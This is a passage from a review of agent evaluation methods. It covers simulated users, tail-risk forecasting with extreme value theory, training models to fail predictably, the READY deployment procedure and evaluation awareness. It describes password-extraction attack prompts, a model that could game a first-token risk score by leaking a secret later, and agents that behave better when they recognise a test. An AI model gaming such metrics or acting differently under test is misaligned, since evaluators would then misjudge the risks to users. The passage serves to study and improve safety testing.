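The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex roles. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), interprets a similar drop in work by Naous and colleagues as a sign that more realistic users expose an assistant's weaknesses. Both explanations are possible, because the success rate could fall when a simulated customer realistically forgets an order number or when one forgets what they wanted, which makes the task impossible. A lower success rate alone is therefore not evidence of realism.

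It is also hard to make a simulated user more human by changing its instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best model scored 76.0. In a small test on 50 tasks, instructions based on the observed differences made some features of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

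Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the user model, keeping GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was based on how many times the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, from zero to five.

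Averaged over the six levels, the simulated success rate is 50% by construction, and the rate with American participants was 45.2%. The average gap within a level was larger, at 15.1 percentage points, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

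Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way Seshadri and colleagues selected them. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing in all five runs, so some tasks at the 0% level probably had a true success rate above 0% even with the simulated user. Selection is a less likely explanation for the gap at 60%, because simulating those tasks again would probably move their success rate slightly towards the overall average of 68%. But with three tasks per level, a few unusual tasks could have a large effect.

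The agent also served some groups worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. A test with one type of simulated customer cannot show such differences. If severe failures are also more common in certain groups, the test will underestimate the tail risk even when its average is right.

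The people in both studies were playing a role, so neither study measured how the agents would do with customers who had a real problem and their own money at stake.

### Do simulated users rank agents correctly?

The studies by Zhou, Sun and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues each used one main agent, so their results don't show whether testing with simulated users would lead to choosing the wrong agent.

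*SimulatorArena* (2025) tests rankings more directly by comparing the ratings that assistants receive in conversations with simulated users and with real ones. It also checks outcomes, such as whether the simulated student in a maths lesson gets the right answer when the real one did. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) adds a check on whether failures have the same cause, which may be the agent, the user or the environment. Two sets of conversations can have the same success rate even if the agent fails at different tasks in each.

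Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six user simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps and games. As with simulated drivers, the most realistic simulator and the one that ranked the agents most accurately were different. The simulator built from profiles of the original users behaved most like them, but the one from *SimulatorArena* agreed best with a reference ranking of the agents.

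Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the measures that researchers use to judge simulated users. They worsened the simulation in ten ways, such as changing the user's goal, ending the conversation early or telling the user to accept broken work, and checked whether each set of measures gave the worsened versions lower scores. Three existing sets detected six, five and six of the ten changes. All three missed a user who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Their combined scores were higher for users who accepted broken work than for unaltered users.

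A new set of measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten changes. They developed it in response to the gaps they had found, so this result doesn't show how well it would detect other changes.

At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that customers had already used. The versions' average failure scores in simulation correlated highly with those in real use. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random ranking of four versions has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right.

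They also used simulation to choose which new versions to try on customers. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different open-weight models and settings, they selected one model for a live trial. The model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in customer satisfaction. This is good evidence that the screening can find a better agent, but it doesn't show whether the rejected agents were worse, because customers never used them. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator.

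Neither comparison gives much evidence about severe failures. By the 3/n rule, 250 simulated conversations without a severe failure would show only that their rate is below 1.2%. Alcobaça and colleagues treat simulation as a screening step before a live trial, which is a weaker claim than saying it predicts real scores.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

A developer may test a model on a million prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed using extreme value theory to forecast the worst cases after release from the test results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain this Gumbel-tail method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and study when it fails.

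The method starts from the probability of a harmful response to each prompt, whether or not such a response occurs during the test. If p is that probability, the prompt's risk score is

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

with natural logarithms. Higher scores are worse. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate ψ for each of M test prompts and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate the share of all prompts that score above the i-th highest as i/(M + 1).
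3. Fit a straight line, log S ≈ aψ + b, to the highest scores, often the top ten, where S is the share from step 2.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed:

$$\hat{Q}(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Suppose a test with 999 prompts has a highest score of −2 and a tenth-highest score of −3, and the fitted line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 1 to the score:

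| One prompt in | Score ψ | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 69% |

Only the first two rows come from the test. No tested prompt has more than a 0.06% chance of a harmful response, but the forecast is that one prompt in a million has at least a 69% chance. A list of pass-or-fail results would probably contain no failures, so an evaluator could not extrapolate from it.

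The forecast is a VaR, not a CVaR, of the risk score at a tail level of 1/n. It measures how likely a harmful response is, not how much harm the response would do.

It also assumes that the highest scores continue along a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of prompts that turn out to be the most dangerous. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, a test with 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt, and the results from ordinary prompts may give no hint of the trick, as with policy A's crashes.

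Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, where p was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They also show that random error usually raises a forecast made from the top ten scores. An evaluator can't rely on this as a safety margin, since a curved tail or a missing kind of prompt can easily outweigh it.

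### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that represents later use. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A filter blocks adjustments that would reduce the error by raising a risk score, and a penalty discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.

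The tests used two settings. In the password game, a small language model has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it, and the prompts are attempts to extract it. About 0.3% of these prompts are much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contains none, while the larger set of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second setting, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The table gives the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks. Calibration means correcting the forecast afterwards, based on its errors in training.

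| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | About 60 | 14 |
| The same, plus calibration | About 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | Below 6 | 15 |
| The same, plus calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |

Changing how a model is trained can make its tail risk easier to predict but also higher. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained the password model without the filter and with a fixed split of the tasks, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. An accurate forecast of a high risk can still help a developer who is willing to cancel a release, but it doesn't protect users if the release goes ahead.

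The filter also made the worst cases safer. In the password game, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct risk reduction. On the grid, the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible return fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training. A version meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

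Training a model on the forecast also makes the forecast a less independent check on that model. The risk score in the password game is based only on the first token, or word fragment, of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token. The trained version leaked it in none, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on its leak rate for these prompts.

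None of these tasks involves a simulated user. In a long conversation, the probability of a severe failure depends on what both sides write, so an evaluator would have to estimate it by repeating the conversation many times. On the grid, though, Schwarzer and Niekum found that training for an accurate forecast works with scores estimated from one to sixteen episodes per layout.

### READY: fixing the test before seeing the results

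Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure for deciding whether a company can put an agent to work. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. It evaluates the agent together with an oversight rule, which determines when a human reviews the agent's work. Where some failures are much worse than others, the procedure can include a limit on CVaR:

1. The evaluator chooses the oversight rule using one set of cases and then freezes it.
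2. Before looking at the results on a second, held-out set, the evaluator also fixes the loss function, the tail level, the highest acceptable CVaR and the confidence level.
3. The agent and the frozen rule handle the held-out cases, and the evaluator calculates the CVaR of the losses.
4. The evaluator resamples the held-out cases many times, recalculates CVaR each time and takes a high percentile of the results as an upper confidence bound.
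5. The system passes only if this bound is within the limit.

Losses are positive in READY, so a higher CVaR is worse. If one customer accounts for several cases, the evaluator resamples customers instead of cases. Anyone who changes the rule after seeing the results needs a new held-out set, which prevents an evaluator from trying different tail levels or loss functions until the agent passes.

The resampling step can miss rare losses. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 100 in 0.5% of cases and no loss otherwise. Its 5% CVaR is 0.005 × 100/0.05 = 10, twice a limit of 5. In a test with 375 cases, there is a 15% chance that no loss occurs. Every resampled set then has a CVaR of 0, and the agent passes, although a 95% confidence bound should keep the chance of wrongly accepting it to 5%. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent with losses of this size meets the limit would take 1,200 cases without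 a loss.

READY partly addresses this by requiring the evaluator to report how many observations the tail estimate uses, and to declare the evidence insufficient if there are too few. Setting a minimum number of cases in advance would be a clearer safeguard.

In their case study, Chatrath and colleagues set a target success rate instead of a limit on CVaR. They had 16 agents answer 750 questions about patient records, using half the questions to choose the oversight rule and the other half for the final test. A human would review any answer in which the agent expressed too little confidence, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviews would lead to the right answer.

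At a target success rate of 76%, agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both passed. Their accuracy without review was almost the same (72.8% and 72.5%), but humans would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. GLM-5.2 had an estimated success rate of 76.2% but failed because its lower confidence bound was 72.5%. The study shows how the procedure handles average reliability, but it doesn't test the CVaR rule.

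### When the agent recognises a test

All these methods rely on an agent behaving in a test as it would in real use. It may not do so if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

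An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the effect on a tail estimate depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose an agent fails severely in 1% of real conversations and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests at random, its measured failure rate is 0.79%, a fairly small error. But severe failures tend to occur in unusual situations, which may also look the most artificial. If the agent recognises 95% of the tests it would otherwise fail, the measured rate drops to 0.05%, and 5,000 test conversations contain about two or three failures instead of 50.

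Running more episodes can't correct this error, and searching for failures may make it worse if the search produces implausible situations. Simulated users may also reveal that an episode is a test, since they write longer and more polite messages than people do. An evaluator can check whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by removing such clues from some episodes and comparing the results, or by repeating real conversations in the test environment. An evaluator who looks for awareness only in the model's written reasoning will miss cases in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it.

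A test can also cause real harm if its tools are not fully separate from the outside world. In several tests in 2026, agents reached real systems by mistake, so evaluators need to check both that the simulated users are realistic and that the test environment is isolated.
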